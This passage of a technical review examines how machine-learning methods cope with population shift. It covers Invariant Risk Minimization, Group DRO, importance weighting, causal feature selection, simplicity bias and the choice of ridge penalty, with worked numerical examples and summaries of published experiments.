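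*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that, for linear models, IRM recovers the best rule based on stable features if there are more environments than dimensions in which the unstable features vary. With fewer environments, some rule that uses only unstable features can have a lower training error than the best stable rule. For nonlinear models, IRM behaves much like ordinary training unless the training environments come close to covering every environment that might arise. A developer with photographs from three or four places is unlikely to meet either condition.

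*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows another way in which IRM's penalty can fail to achieve its aim. On simple problems modelled on those that motivated IRM, the practical version can miss the stable relation and do worse in new environments than ordinary training. These failures occur even with unlimited data, and the method is also very sensitive to chance variation in small samples.

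### Group DRO

Group DRO requires a group label for every training case but not for the cases on which the model is later used. It minimises the highest average loss in any group. A population that mixes the same groups in any proportions can't have a higher average loss than its worst group, so this also minimises the worst case over all changes in subgroup shares. Sagawa and colleagues keep a weight q for each group and repeat four steps:

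1. Pick a group at random, with equal probability, and draw a training case from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × the loss on that case), where η is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they sum to 1.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on that case, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

With four groups, each weight starts at 0.25. If η were 0.5 (large, for illustration) and a waterbird on land had a loss of 2, the update would multiply its group's weight by e ≈ 2.72. Dividing by the total would then make that weight 0.48 and the others 0.17 each. An earlier version of the method trained only on the worst group at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings.

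They tested Group DRO on the bird photographs and on two larger datasets. In 162,770 photographs of celebrities, a network had to tell blond hair from dark, and only 1,387 photographs showed blond men. In 206,175 pairs of sentences, a language model called BERT had to decide whether the first sentence entailed the second, contradicted it or did neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, and the rarest group was the 1,521 entailments that contained such a word.

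For the two image tasks, strong weight decay meant raising λ from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for birds and 0.1 for faces. Early stopping cut training on the photographs to one pass, from 300 for birds and 50 for faces, and training on the sentences to three passes, from 20. The table gives accuracy on new cases from the worst group.

| Task | Regularisation | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
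| Birds | usual | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Birds | strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Birds | early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Faces | usual | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Faces | strong weight decay | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Faces | early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Sentences | usual | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Sentences | early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With the usual regularisation, Group DRO made almost no difference on faces and sentences. It gained 17 points on the birds, according to Sagawa and colleagues' own figures, although they say it made almost no difference on any of the three tasks. With strong weight decay or early stopping, the gains over ordinary training were much larger, and average accuracy fell only slightly. On the birds, Group DRO with strong weight decay classified 96.6% of new photographs correctly, compared with 97.3% for ordinary training at the usual settings.

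### Why the penalty and the groups need each other

Large networks can memorise every training case, including the rare ones, which leaves no group with a high training loss. In the second step above, a loss close to zero multiplies the weight by about exp(0) = 1, so the weights hardly change. The fourth step then hardly changes the model either. The worst group's error on new cases may still be high, but the method uses only the training loss.

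A strong penalty stops the network from fitting every training example, so it must make some mistakes. Ordinary training concentrates them in rare groups, because errors there barely affect average accuracy. With strong weight decay and ordinary training, the bird classifier was right on 97.6% of the training photographs overall but on only 35.7% of those in its worst group. Group DRO raised worst-group training accuracy to 97.5%, and because the penalty also limited overfitting, the classifier kept much of that accuracy on new photographs.

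The table is therefore evidence against simplification as a general precaution. Developers who suspected a population change and added strong weight decay without using the group labels would have cut worst-group accuracy on the birds from 60.0% to 21.3%.

Not every penalty works with Group DRO. On the sentence task, Sagawa and colleagues found that early stopping improved worst-group accuracy, but weight decay did not at any of the seven strengths they tried, between 0.01 and 10.

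Even with strong weight decay, the network overfitted the rare groups more than the common ones. Accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and new photographs for the smallest group of birds, but by only 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding C/√n to the loss of a group with n cases. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the smallest group and 0.03 to that of the largest, which has about 3,500 photographs. The correction raised worst-group accuracy on the birds from 84.6% to 90.5%, although average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On the faces, worst-group accuracy rose by about one point.

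The group labels don't have to be perfect. In another test on the faces, the researchers replaced gender with lipstick wearing and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which made 64 groups. Group DRO's accuracy in the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when it used the true groups and 37.8% for ordinary training. Somebody still had to suspect that an attribute related to gender would matter.

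### Importance weighting

Importance weighting is an older way to use knowledge of a change. It works like reweighting the rare groups in the bird photographs, except that each case's weight depends on how much more common its kind will become. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this on a range of networks and datasets. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but after enough training, weights of up to 256 to 1 mostly gave the same results as no weights.

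Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain this through margins. A case's margin m measures how far its score lies on the correct side of the boundary. With the logistic loss, a case that the model classifies confidently adds about exp(−m) to the total. Giving it a weight of 256 turns this into

256 × exp(−m) = exp(−(m − 5.5))

which is the same as lowering its margin by 5.5. If the model can separate the classes completely, further training keeps raising all the scores, and the margins grow without limit. A difference of 5.5 matters when margins are around 5 but hardly at all when they are around 500.

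Weight decay keeps the scores from growing indefinitely, which fits Byrd and Lipton's finding that it restored some of the effect of importance weighting. Dropout did not restore the effect. They also noticed that how much an importance weight counts then depends on the penalty strength, λ. A developer who knows exactly how the population will change therefore still has to find the λ at which the importance weights have the intended effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, reached broadly the same conclusions.

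Even when reweighting has an effect, it can go wrong. Sagawa and colleagues compared Group DRO with training that sampled every group equally often, and tuned the penalty and the stopping time for both. On the birds, equal sampling did nearly as well as Group DRO, with worst-group accuracy of 88.0% against 91.4%. It did somewhat worse on the faces, with 83.3% against 88.9%. On the sentences it reached 64.8%, below both ordinary training at 66.4% and Group DRO at 77.7%. Equal sampling fixes each group's weight in advance, regardless of how hard the group is to learn, and here it seems to have overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of the others.

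More recent experiments agree that the penalty matters but not on how strong it should be:

- *STaR-DRO* (2026) describes a variant of Group DRO for Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. Raising weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the loss on held-out cases in all nine groups and brought the groups closer together. This is a comparison of only two settings.
- In *Rank2Replace* (2026), raising weight decay from 0 to 0.1 increased Group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 53.4% to 58.2% at one learning rate (the size of the training steps) and reduced it from 58.3% to 49.3% at a rate ten times higher. With IRM, the same increase in weight decay raised worst-group accuracy from 51.1% to 60.5% at the higher rate.
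- *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applied Group DRO to classifiers that had already finished training. It helped on most datasets, but the researchers suspect that it often barely changed the model, because the loss was close to its minimum from the start.

### Do causal features transfer better?

Causal knowledge is an obvious candidate for identifying which relations will last when the population changes. Smoking should raise the risk of diabetes in every population, whereas the association between diabetes and health insurance may depend on local rules. A modeller could therefore keep only the causes of the outcome as inputs, which would also simplify the model.

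Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data. The outcomes included diabetes, income, unemployment, voting and death in hospital, and each dataset covered several populations, which they call domains. For diabetes, for instance, the domains were racial groups. They used published research and expert advice to sort the inputs for each task:

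- **causal**, if the input almost certainly influences the outcome and the reverse is hard to argue, such as education or former smoking for diabetes
- **arguably causal**, a wider set that adds inputs which plausibly influence the outcome, even if the outcome may also influence them, such as obesity
- **anti-causal**, if the outcome influences the input, such as high blood pressure

They then trained tree-based models, neural networks and specialised methods on each set of inputs, about 42,000 models in all. They tuned and selected the models on held-out cases from the old domains and tested them in both the old and new domains.

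In all 16 tasks, the models with every input were the most accurate in both the old and the new domains, within the margin of error. The models with the arguably causal inputs came next, and those with only the strictly causal inputs came last. Restricting the inputs didn't make accuracy more stable either. In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less between domains with all the inputs than with the causal ones. The causal models' drop was clearly smaller only in the task of predicting death in hospital, because they predicted the more common outcome for everybody. In all five tasks with anti-causal inputs, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains.

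IRM and four other causal training methods did no better than standard models that used the arguably causal inputs, in any of the eight tasks with enough domains to run them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had reported something similar for image data in 2020. Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of the inputs for each task. Only a few subsets significantly outperformed the full set, all in the task of predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly. Each of them left out the skill the question tested, which is almost certainly a cause.

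This result is partly due to how little information the strict sets contained. For death in hospital, the causal models had five of the 7,491 inputs, and in seven of the 16 tasks they often did little more than predict the more common outcome. The wider sets are a fairer test, with 1,445 inputs for death in hospital and 17 of 25 for diabetes. They still gave no advantage, and in 15 tasks the drop in accuracy was indistinguishable from the drop with all inputs.

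Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the theory that causal models perform best in the worst case when the inputs may change by any amount and the mechanism behind the outcome stays fixed, but they doubt that typical tabular datasets meet those conditions. If the domains differ only in their mix of inputs, for example, the best rule that uses every input is the same in all of them, and dropping inputs can only lose information.

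Machlanski and colleagues reply that the study didn't test causal knowledge properly. They re-examined its measurements of how much each input's relation to the outcome changed between domains. In the income task, place of birth and race were labelled causal, but their relations to the outcome changed a great deal, while those of many non-causal inputs hardly changed. Either the labels were wrong or unmeasured variables were disturbing the relations. In their simulation, the causal rule performs best once the non-causal inputs' relations to the outcome reverse.

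This explains the result, but a typical developer is unlikely to label the inputs better than Nastl and Hardt, who had consulted the research literature for every task. The developer needs to know which inputs are stable, and the label "causal" turned out to be a poor guide to that.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, blame hidden confounders, unmeasured variables that influence both the inputs and the outcome. When a confounder's distribution differs between environments, every relation among the measured variables may change, and a method that searches for a constant one will then fail. They argue that a model should instead learn how the relation depends on the environment.

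Suppose that y = x − 2μ, where μ is the environment's average of x. Within each environment, y rises by 1 for each unit of x, but environments with a higher average of x have a lower average of y. A rule fitted to pooled data from environments whose averages are far apart would predict that y falls as x rises. In a similar simulation by Reddy and colleagues, IRM and Group DRO produced the same error. Giving the model each environment's average of x as an extra input solves the problem. This also works in a new environment if the pattern across environments continues to hold, and the developer can calculate the new average from unlabelled cases.

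Even extra inputs that aren't causes can help in the same way if they carry information about the confounder. The accuracies the team later published are less one-sided than Nastl and Hardt's. In slides for *When Shifts Happen*, tree-based models were right on 77.0% of cases in new environments with all inputs, 76.7% with the arguably causal inputs and 69.9% with the causal ones. A plain neural network did slightly better with the arguably causal inputs (73.8%) than with all inputs (73.3%).

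Causal knowledge may be more useful when the developer also has a few labelled cases from the new population. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with skin cancer. Two patient populations differ in skin tone, which changes how one symptom appears, but nobody knows whether a second symptom is also affected. The developer can fit two rules on the old population, one that uses only the causes of the disease and one that adds the second symptom, then use the new cases to choose between them.

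For linear rules, Kostin and colleagues show how many labelled cases from the new population are needed to choose between candidates. If the candidates' squared errors in that population differ by Δ, a careful procedure needs a number proportional to 1/Δ, as long as the old data are plentiful and the inputs haven't moved too far. With fewer, no method can choose reliably, even with unlimited data from the old population. Ignoring constant factors, a difference of 0.01 requires about 100 labelled cases with the careful procedure, but may require about 10,000 with simple cross-validation, which picks whichever rule does better on held-out cases. Large population changes tend to widen the difference between the candidates, so a few cases are enough when a wrong choice would do the most harm.

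## Whether the simplest pattern is also the stable one

Hand's argument for simple models assumes that the broad features of a population last longer than its details. If they do, a penalty on complexity should leave a model with the patterns that will last. But some of the simplest patterns in a dataset, such as the link between a type of bird and the scenery behind it, are unstable, and the penalty can make a model depend on them more.

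### Two correlated inputs

Suppose a linear rule has a stable input s and an unstable input u, each with variance 1, and the outcome always equals s. In the training population, the inputs have a correlation of 0.8. With ample data, least squares without a penalty gives s a coefficient of 1 and u a coefficient of 0. This rule makes no errors in the training population or in a new one, however u changes.

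Ridge with λ = 0.5 gives s a coefficient of about 0.53 and u a coefficient of about 0.25. The mean squared error is about 0.09 in the training population. If the correlation between the inputs reverses to −0.8, the error rises to about 0.46.

Ridge spreads the weight because it penalises squared coefficients. Moving from coefficients of 1 and 0 to 0.9 and 0.1 lowers the sum of squares from 1 to 0.82, which at λ = 0.5 cuts the penalty by 0.09. The move adds only 0.004 to the training error, because s and u usually have similar values. Only cases in which s and u differ can show which of them matters, and they differ little in the training data.

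| λ | Coefficient of s | Coefficient of u | Error, correlation 0.8 | Error, correlation −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| no limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The coefficient of u peaks at λ = 0.6 and then falls, because a strong penalty shrinks every coefficient. But it keeps growing relative to the coefficient of s, from 17% of it at λ = 0.1 to 77% at λ = 10. A classifier that checks only whether the score is above zero would therefore depend more on u as λ increased.

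A modeller may still want the penalty when data are few and noisy. Suppose the outcome also contains noise with a variance of 10, and there are only 100 training cases. The unpenalised fit no longer separates s from u reliably. Its expected error, beyond the unavoidable noise, is about 0.21 in the training population and 0.94 if the correlation reverses. With λ = 0.5 the two errors are about 0.16 and 0.54, so the penalty reduces the error in both populations. With 10,000 cases the unpenalised errors drop to about 0.002 and 0.009, while the penalised errors are still about 0.09 and 0.46.

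### How reliance changes with the penalty

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse the same problem with many stable and unstable inputs. They measure how much a model relies on the unstable ones in three steps:

1. Take a case and replace its stable inputs with those of an unrelated case, leaving the unstable inputs alone. In a photograph of a boat on blue water, this would mean pasting a truck over the boat and keeping the water.
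2. Record the model's prediction for the altered case.
3. Across many cases, calculate the covariance C between these predictions and the original outcomes.

If the predictions still follow the original label, "boat", only the background can be the cause. A model that ignores the background has C = 0. In the two-input example, C is 0.8 times the coefficient of u, which gives C = 0.20 at λ = 0.5.

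The measure also gives a lower bound on the error in a population where the stable and unstable inputs are independent. If the predictions and the outcomes each have mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared error there is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²), so when the reliance C is 0.6, the error is at least 0.4.

Bombari and Mondelli prove that C is zero on average for linear regression with no penalty and enough data for a unique solution. With a penalty, C is generally not zero on average. For this case they derive a formula for C that becomes accurate as the numbers of inputs and cases grow together. They use this formula to set upper limits on C that depend on λ and three properties of the data.

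The limits are lower when the stable and unstable inputs are less correlated, and C is zero when the correlation is zero. They are also lower when the stable inputs leave more of the variance in the unstable ones unexplained, because a fit can separate the two only through that variance. In the two-input example, the unexplained share is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The limits are higher when the unstable inputs have a large variance along a single direction.

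Bombari and Mondelli define a simple feature as one with most of its variance in a few directions. The pixels of a blue background are an example, because they tend to change together. When directions are uncorrelated, ridge regression with penalty λ keeps a share t/(t + λ) of the coefficient along a direction with variance t. At λ = 0.5, a feature with a variance of 1 in a single direction keeps 67% of its coefficient. If the same total variance is spread evenly over ten directions, each coefficient keeps only 17%. Ridge therefore suppresses a complex pattern much more than a simple one, regardless of which is stable.

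For developers, the most important result is that tuning λ on held-out cases selects a model that relies to some extent on the unstable inputs, because those inputs carry information about the outcome in the training population. As λ rises from zero, the error on new cases from that population first falls and later rises. Reliance on the unstable inputs also rises from zero, and with enough cases per input it is still rising at the λ where that error is lowest.

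The proof assumes inputs with a bell-shaped distribution, a linear true relation, and stable inputs that are uncorrelated with one another and have variance 1. It also concerns reliance, which is only one source of error in a new population. In the example with 100 noisy cases, the penalty raised average reliance from 0 to about 0.2 but still lowered the error after the reversal, because the reduction in the fit's variance outweighed the effect of the added reliance.

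Bombari and Mondelli checked the theory on two sets of images that break its assumptions. One was Color-MNIST, which contains coloured handwritten digits. They used only the zeros and ones, and the colour matched the digit in about 98% of images. Around λ = 0.1, increasing λ still reduced the test error but increased reliance on colour, which kept rising until λ was about 10.

The other set contained 10,000 photographs of boats and trucks from CIFAR-10, with the background as the unstable feature. They fixed λ at 1 and spread the backgrounds' variance more evenly over different directions, which makes a background harder to learn. The less evenly they spread it, the more the model relied on the background and the lower its ordinary test error was. The results on the two image sets support the theory's qualitative predictions for linear models, although boats and trucks with altered backgrounds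 differ greatly from a population that has changed naturally.

### The penalty hidden in a large model

As the two-input example suggests, a developer with plenty of data could stop a linear model from relying on the unstable feature by switching the penalty off, but a large network can keep much of its reliance. Bombari and Mondelli trained a two-layer network on both image sets and found substantial reliance even with λ close to zero.

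They explain this with the random feature model, the network with one untrained layer that Tripuraneni and colleagues also studied. When it has many more features than training cases, its predictions are almost the same as those of a linear ridge regression on the original inputs. With no explicit penalty, the equivalent penalty strength is

effective λ = κ × (number of inputs / number of training cases)

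where κ measures how curved the network's fixed activation function is. An explicit penalty adds to this amount. In simulations with 800 inputs and 2,000 cases, a common S-shaped curve gave an effective λ of about 0.05 and clear reliance on the unstable inputs. A nearly straight curve gave about 0.005 and almost no reliance.

Tripuraneni and colleagues treated this implicit penalty as an advantage, but their theory includes no unstable feature that the penalty could favour. The formula also implies that the penalty weakens as the number of cases grows relative to the number of inputs, so the amount of data can affect which feature a model uses.

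### A price for every rule

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, develop this idea with description length. They imagine sending someone the labels of a dataset in as few bits as possible, when the receiver already has the inputs. The sender first describes a rule for predicting the labels and then sends whatever corrections the rule needs:

total cost = model cost + N × average data cost per case

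The model cost is the rule's description length, the data cost is small when the rule predicts well, and N is the number of training cases. Marty and colleagues propose that a neural network behaves roughly as if it chose the rule with the lowest total cost.

Since the model cost is paid only once, a small dataset favours a cheap, rough rule and a large one favours an expensive, accurate rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that photographs of birds come from several nature reserves, and three rules are available:

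- The background alone costs 100 bits to describe and 0.8 bits per label.
- The bird's shape costs 1,000 bits and 0.5 per label.
- A site rule uses small marks left by each camera to identify the reserve, then applies that reserve's own link between background and bird. It costs 5,000 bits and 0.1 per label.

| Training cases | Background | Shape | Site rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 1,500 | 5,100 |
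| 5,000 | 4,100 | 3,500 | 5,500 |
| 20,000 | 16,100 | 11,000 | 7,000 |

The model uses the background when trained on up to 3,000 cases, the shape from 3,000 to 10,000, and the site rule beyond that. Only the shape works in a new reserve, so the model is robust only when trained on 3,000 to 10,000 cases.

Marty and colleagues describe the two ends of this range as separate scenarios. At the lower end, a robust rule competes with a simpler shortcut, and more data help because the shortcut's errors then count more heavily against it. At the upper end, the robust rule competes with a more complex one that exploits details of the training environments, and more data do harm. They conclude that limiting the training data can sometimes act as regularisation.

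The range may not exist. If the site rule took only 2,000 bits to encode, it would overtake the shape at 2,500 cases, before the shape overtook the background, and no sample size would produce the robust model.

### Testing the description-length account

To test the account, Marty and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green and had a network decide whether each digit was at least 5. Colour was linked to the label in opposite directions in the two environments, so colour alone was informative only when one environment was more common. In some versions of the dataset, a watermark in the last column of pixels identified the environment.

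A rule's model cost is hard to measure directly, so they estimated it in three steps:

1. Shuffle the other features so that only one, such as colour, predicts the label.
2. Train a network on a small sample, record how well it predicts the next block of labels, add that block to the sample, and train a new network.
3. Add up how many more bits these early networks need for the labels than the final one does.

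In this test, a feature is "simple" if the kind of network in question can learn it from a few cases.

In the shortcut scenario, 75% of the images came from one environment, so colour predicted the label three times out of four, while the digit's shape predicted it perfectly. Networks relied on colour when trained on small samples and on shape when trained on larger ones.

In the opposite scenario, the two environments were equally common and the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so shape could predict at most 85% of them correctly. A network that identified the environment from the watermark and combined it with the colour could predict every label, including the flipped ones, but it had to memorise 100 watermark patterns. The networks relied on shape most at intermediate sample sizes, then less at larger ones as they learned to use the watermarks.

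Marty and colleagues repeated the comparison while varying how well each feature predicted the label and the number of watermark patterns. The sample sizes at which the networks switched features correlated closely with the theory's predictions (r = 0.976). Each switch was more gradual than the theory predicts, because networks near the threshold used both features at once.

The high correlation is partly to be expected, since the researchers estimated the model costs by training the same kind of network on each feature separately. The result shows that learning curves for single features can predict which of several competing features a network will use. The evidence comes from small networks and artificial images, because the method requires training a new network for every point on the curve. A developer using the method would also need to know the competing features in advance.

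The experiment kept weight decay fixed, but the cost formula suggests what a stronger penalty might do. If every bit of model cost counted twice, the range in which the model uses shape in the bird example would move from 3,000–10,000 cases to 6,000–20,000. With 15,000 cases, the model would then use shape instead of the site rule and do better in a new reserve, but with 4,000 it would use the background instead of shape and do worse.

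### Shortcuts that networks learn first

According to *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025), Shah and colleagues provided early evidence in 2020 that simplicity bias can be harmful. They used synthetic datasets to show that an excessive bias towards simple functions contributes to poor performance in new populations and to vulnerability to adversarial attacks, which are small input changes designed to cause mistakes.

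LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) have since proved a version of the effect in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. In their setup, the label depends on whether two inputs, each +1 or −1, are different. Neither input alone predicts the label, so the network has to learn how they combine. A third input, the shortcut, equals the label in most cases. The network has two layers, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, adjusts its weights after each small batch of cases.

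The network provably learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. Once it can use the shortcut to classify most cases confidently, those cases have little further effect on training, and it learns the true rule more slowly. It ends up right on nearly all the cases where the shortcut works and wrong on nearly all the exceptions. This happens even with enough training cases to learn the true rule if there were no shortcut.

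The theorem applies when exceptions become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. If they remain a constant share of the data, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule but retains the shortcut. This fits the description-length account, in which a shortcut loses its advantage once its errors add enough to the description length.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, tried to change the bias itself. They built on earlier findings that much of this bias comes from the activation function, the fixed curve a network applies inside each unit. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Their method searches for a better curve by training a network repeatedly, each time from new random weights, and adjusting the curve to improve performance on held-out data.

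One of their tests changed the population. Each training image joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, and both halves predicted the label. In the test images, only one half did. The standard ReLU network relied on the digit, the simpler half, and when only the photograph was informative, it did no better than the 10% accuracy expected from guessing.

With a different activation function, the network relied more on the photographs. But the researchers had found this function using held-out images in which only the photograph predicted the label, so their search was set up to favour the photograph. The network also remained less accurate than one trained on such images, and with enough training it went back to relying mainly on the digit.

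Their other experiments show that simplicity bias can be a poor fit even when the population doesn't change. For ordinary image classification, the search found curves very similar to existing ones, with little gain in accuracy. On 16 tabular datasets, standard networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned curves closed the gap by allowing sharper changes in the prediction. Across 22 arithmetic tasks, a single learned curve averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

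The best level of complexity also varied among the tabular datasets, and simple functions were the most accurate on some. This weakens any general presumption that the simpler of two rules is true. It doesn't show which rule would stay accurate longer as the population changes, because these tests used cases from the training population.

### When the bias towards simple patterns helps

Chang and colleagues found a more favourable pattern in CLIP, the family of models trained on images and captions. They strengthened the simplicity bias by smoothing the activation functions or scaling down certain internal weights. They checked this by comparing how strongly a model responded to broad, gradual variations in an image and to fine detail. In one CLIP model, smoothing the activation functions raised the ratio between the two responses from 1.59 to 2.42.

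After fine-tuning, models with a stronger simplicity bias did better in tests on changed populations, including wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, but those with a weaker bias were more robust to adversarial attacks. The best setting depended on the type of network. Transformers, which already had a stronger simplicity bias, generally needed less strengthening and sometimes did best with a shift towards complexity. One possible explanation is that fine detail was less stable than broad shape in these images, but the study didn't establish which features had changed.

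*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) gives clearer evidence, because the researchers controlled the unstable feature. It compares SGD with Muon, a faster training method that the developers of the language model DeepSeek-V4 have adopted. Muon rescales the update to each table of weights as a whole, so that every independent direction in the update has the same size.

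In simple linear networks, ordinary gradient descent learns patterns one at a time, from strongest to weakest. The time each takes is inversely proportional to its strength, so if one pattern is four times as strong as another, the weaker one takes four times as long. A simplified version of the Muon optimiser learns both at the same speed, so it lacks the kind of simplicity bias in which a network starts with a simple solution and gradually adds complexity.

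The researchers then trained image networks on handwritten digits, each with one extra pixel whose position revealed the label. They tested the networks on digits without the pixel and varied its brightness in training:

- When the pixel was faint, the SGD network reached the higher accuracy on plain digits. It concentrated on the digit, the stronger pattern, while the Muon network learned the pixel at the same time.
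- When the pixel was bright, the Muon network did better. SGD now concentrated on the pixel, while Muon still learned something about the digit.

The same simplicity bias helped or hurt depending on a single property of the unstable feature. These figures are the highest accuracies each network reached during training, which the researchers could identify because they had digits without the pixel. A developer who didn't know about the pixel might stop training at a worse point.

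Simplicity bias also helped when a single simple rule covered both old and new cases. In another experiment, small transformers learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. The transformer trained with SGD could then count in steps of −2, which were not in its training data, nearly as well as in steps of 2. The one trained with Muon did much worse. It had learned the steps more separately, while the SGD-trained one had learned structure they shared.

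Teney and colleagues changed the activation function, Dragutinović and colleagues changed the training method, and each change altered which feature the network used. Simplicity bias therefore has more than one source, and setting λ to zero removes at most one of them.

### Which pattern is more complex?

The evidence for and against simplification is consistent, because the effect depends on which pattern is more complex. A simplified model loses the more complex pattern first, which helps if that pattern is the unstable one and does harm if it is the stable one.

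The two-input example can illustrate both cases. Distinguishing s from u is the complex part of the task, since the inputs seldom differ in training. In the original version, ridge did harm by moving weight from the stable input, s, to the unstable one, u. Now suppose the outcome equals u in training but −u in the new population, while the correlation between the outcome and s stays at 0.8. Without a penalty, the rule uses u alone, and its error in the new population is 4. Ridge with λ = 0.5 gives u a coefficient of 0.53 and s a coefficient of 0.25, and the error falls to 1.8. The penalty again spreads weight across the two inputs, but this time the weight moves towards the stable one.

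Earlier results also fit this condition. Ridge helped in a simulation by Miller and colleagues, where the fragile inputs varied very little and so counted as the complex pattern under ridge's penalty. Strong weight decay without group labels did harm on the bird photographs, where the scenery was the simpler pattern.

However, which of two patterns counts as simpler depends on the method. For ridge, it depends largely on scale. If the modeller records u in units half as large, all its values double but the input contains the same information. At λ = 0.5, the reliance in the original example nevertheless rises from 0.20 to 0.31, because a smaller coefficient can now produce the same effect. Brightening the pixel in the digit images had a similar influence on SGD. In the description-length account, the simpler pattern is the one that a particular network needs fewer cases to learn.

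The structure of the network can also change the order. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules always gave the same label in the training data. One marked a string positive if it had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other if the brackets were properly nested. The test strings had equal numbers but broke the nesting rule, as in ")(", so they showed which rule a model had learned. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary cases.

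The effect of weight decay depended on the number of layers:

- **One layer.** Without weight decay, some models judged the test strings by their first symbol alone, although they didn't do this with ordinary strings. With weight decay, all of them used the counting rule.
- **Two layers.** Weight decay made the nesting rule more common.
- **Three layers.** Weight decay made the counting rule more common.

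If the developer wants the model to learn nesting, weight decay helped the two-layer models and harmed the three-layer ones. In the one-layer models, it replaced a crude shortcut with a consistent rule that gives the wrong answer on every test string. The shortcut had at least been right on strings that began with a closing bracket. Li and colleagues conclude that regularisation promotes systematic rules, but that the simplest rule depends on the model's settings.

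A developer who knew only the accuracy on ordinary cases could not have told these models apart. But Li and colleagues found that many of the models had components whose attention, the weight they gave to each symbol, tracked where a string broke the nesting rule. Models with a component that did this on ordinary strings were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the test strings. The researchers knew what to look for, though, because they knew both candidate rules in advance.

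## How strong the penalty should be, and whether it can be chosen in advance

Even a modeller who knows that the stable pattern is the simpler one still has to set the penalty strength λ. The usual method is cross-validation:

1. Split the training cases at random into, say, five equal parts.
2. For each candidate λ, fit the model to four parts and measure its error on the fifth. Repeat until every part has served as the test.
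3. Keep the λ with the lowest average error, and refit the model to all the cases.

Every test case comes from the training population, so the chosen λ suits that population. This λ usually falls towards zero as data accumulate, whether or not the population is about to change. It can also leave a model relying on unstable inputs, as Bombari and Mondelli proved for ridge regression.

### One coefficient

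Suppose the outcome is β times a single input with variance 1, and that noise is negligible. Ridge then returns b = β/(1 + λ), a formula that *TRACE* (2026) derives for any number of uncorrelated inputs. If the coefficient in the new population is β′, the best penalty makes b equal to β′:

best λ = β/β′ − 1

With β = 1 in training:

| New coefficient | Best λ | Error at λ = 0 | Error at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
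| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1.25 | −0.2 | 0.06 | 0.56 |

A negative λ rewards large coefficients instead of penalising them. In this example, ridge still has a unique solution as long as λ is above −1. Cross-validation would choose λ = 0 in every row, because the training population is always the same.

A modeller who is unsure of the future coefficient should aim for the average of the possible values, since that minimises the expected squared error. If 0.5 and 1.25 are equally likely, the average is 0.875 and the best λ is 0.14. A penalty is therefore justified here only if the modeller expects the relation to weaken on average, as Hand expected of the details in a population.

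### When the best penalty is negative

Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, study the best ridge penalty when there are many inputs and a limited number of cases. Their benchmark for an unchanged population is a formula that Dobriban and Wager published in 2018:

λ* = φ / SNR

Here φ is the number of inputs divided by the number of training cases. SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the sum of the squared true coefficients (the signal) divided by the noise variance σ². With 200 inputs, 1,000 cases, a signal of 1 and a noise variance of 2, φ is 0.2, SNR is 0.5 and the best λ is 0.4. With 10,000 cases, the best λ is 0.04.

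The formula assumes a linear relation, noise that is independent of the inputs, and true coefficients that behave like random draws with mean zero and the same variance for every input. If the coefficients and the noise are also bell-shaped, Bayes' rule explains the result. With d inputs and m cases, the most probable coefficients minimise

(sum of squared residuals)/σ² + d × Σbⱼ²/signal

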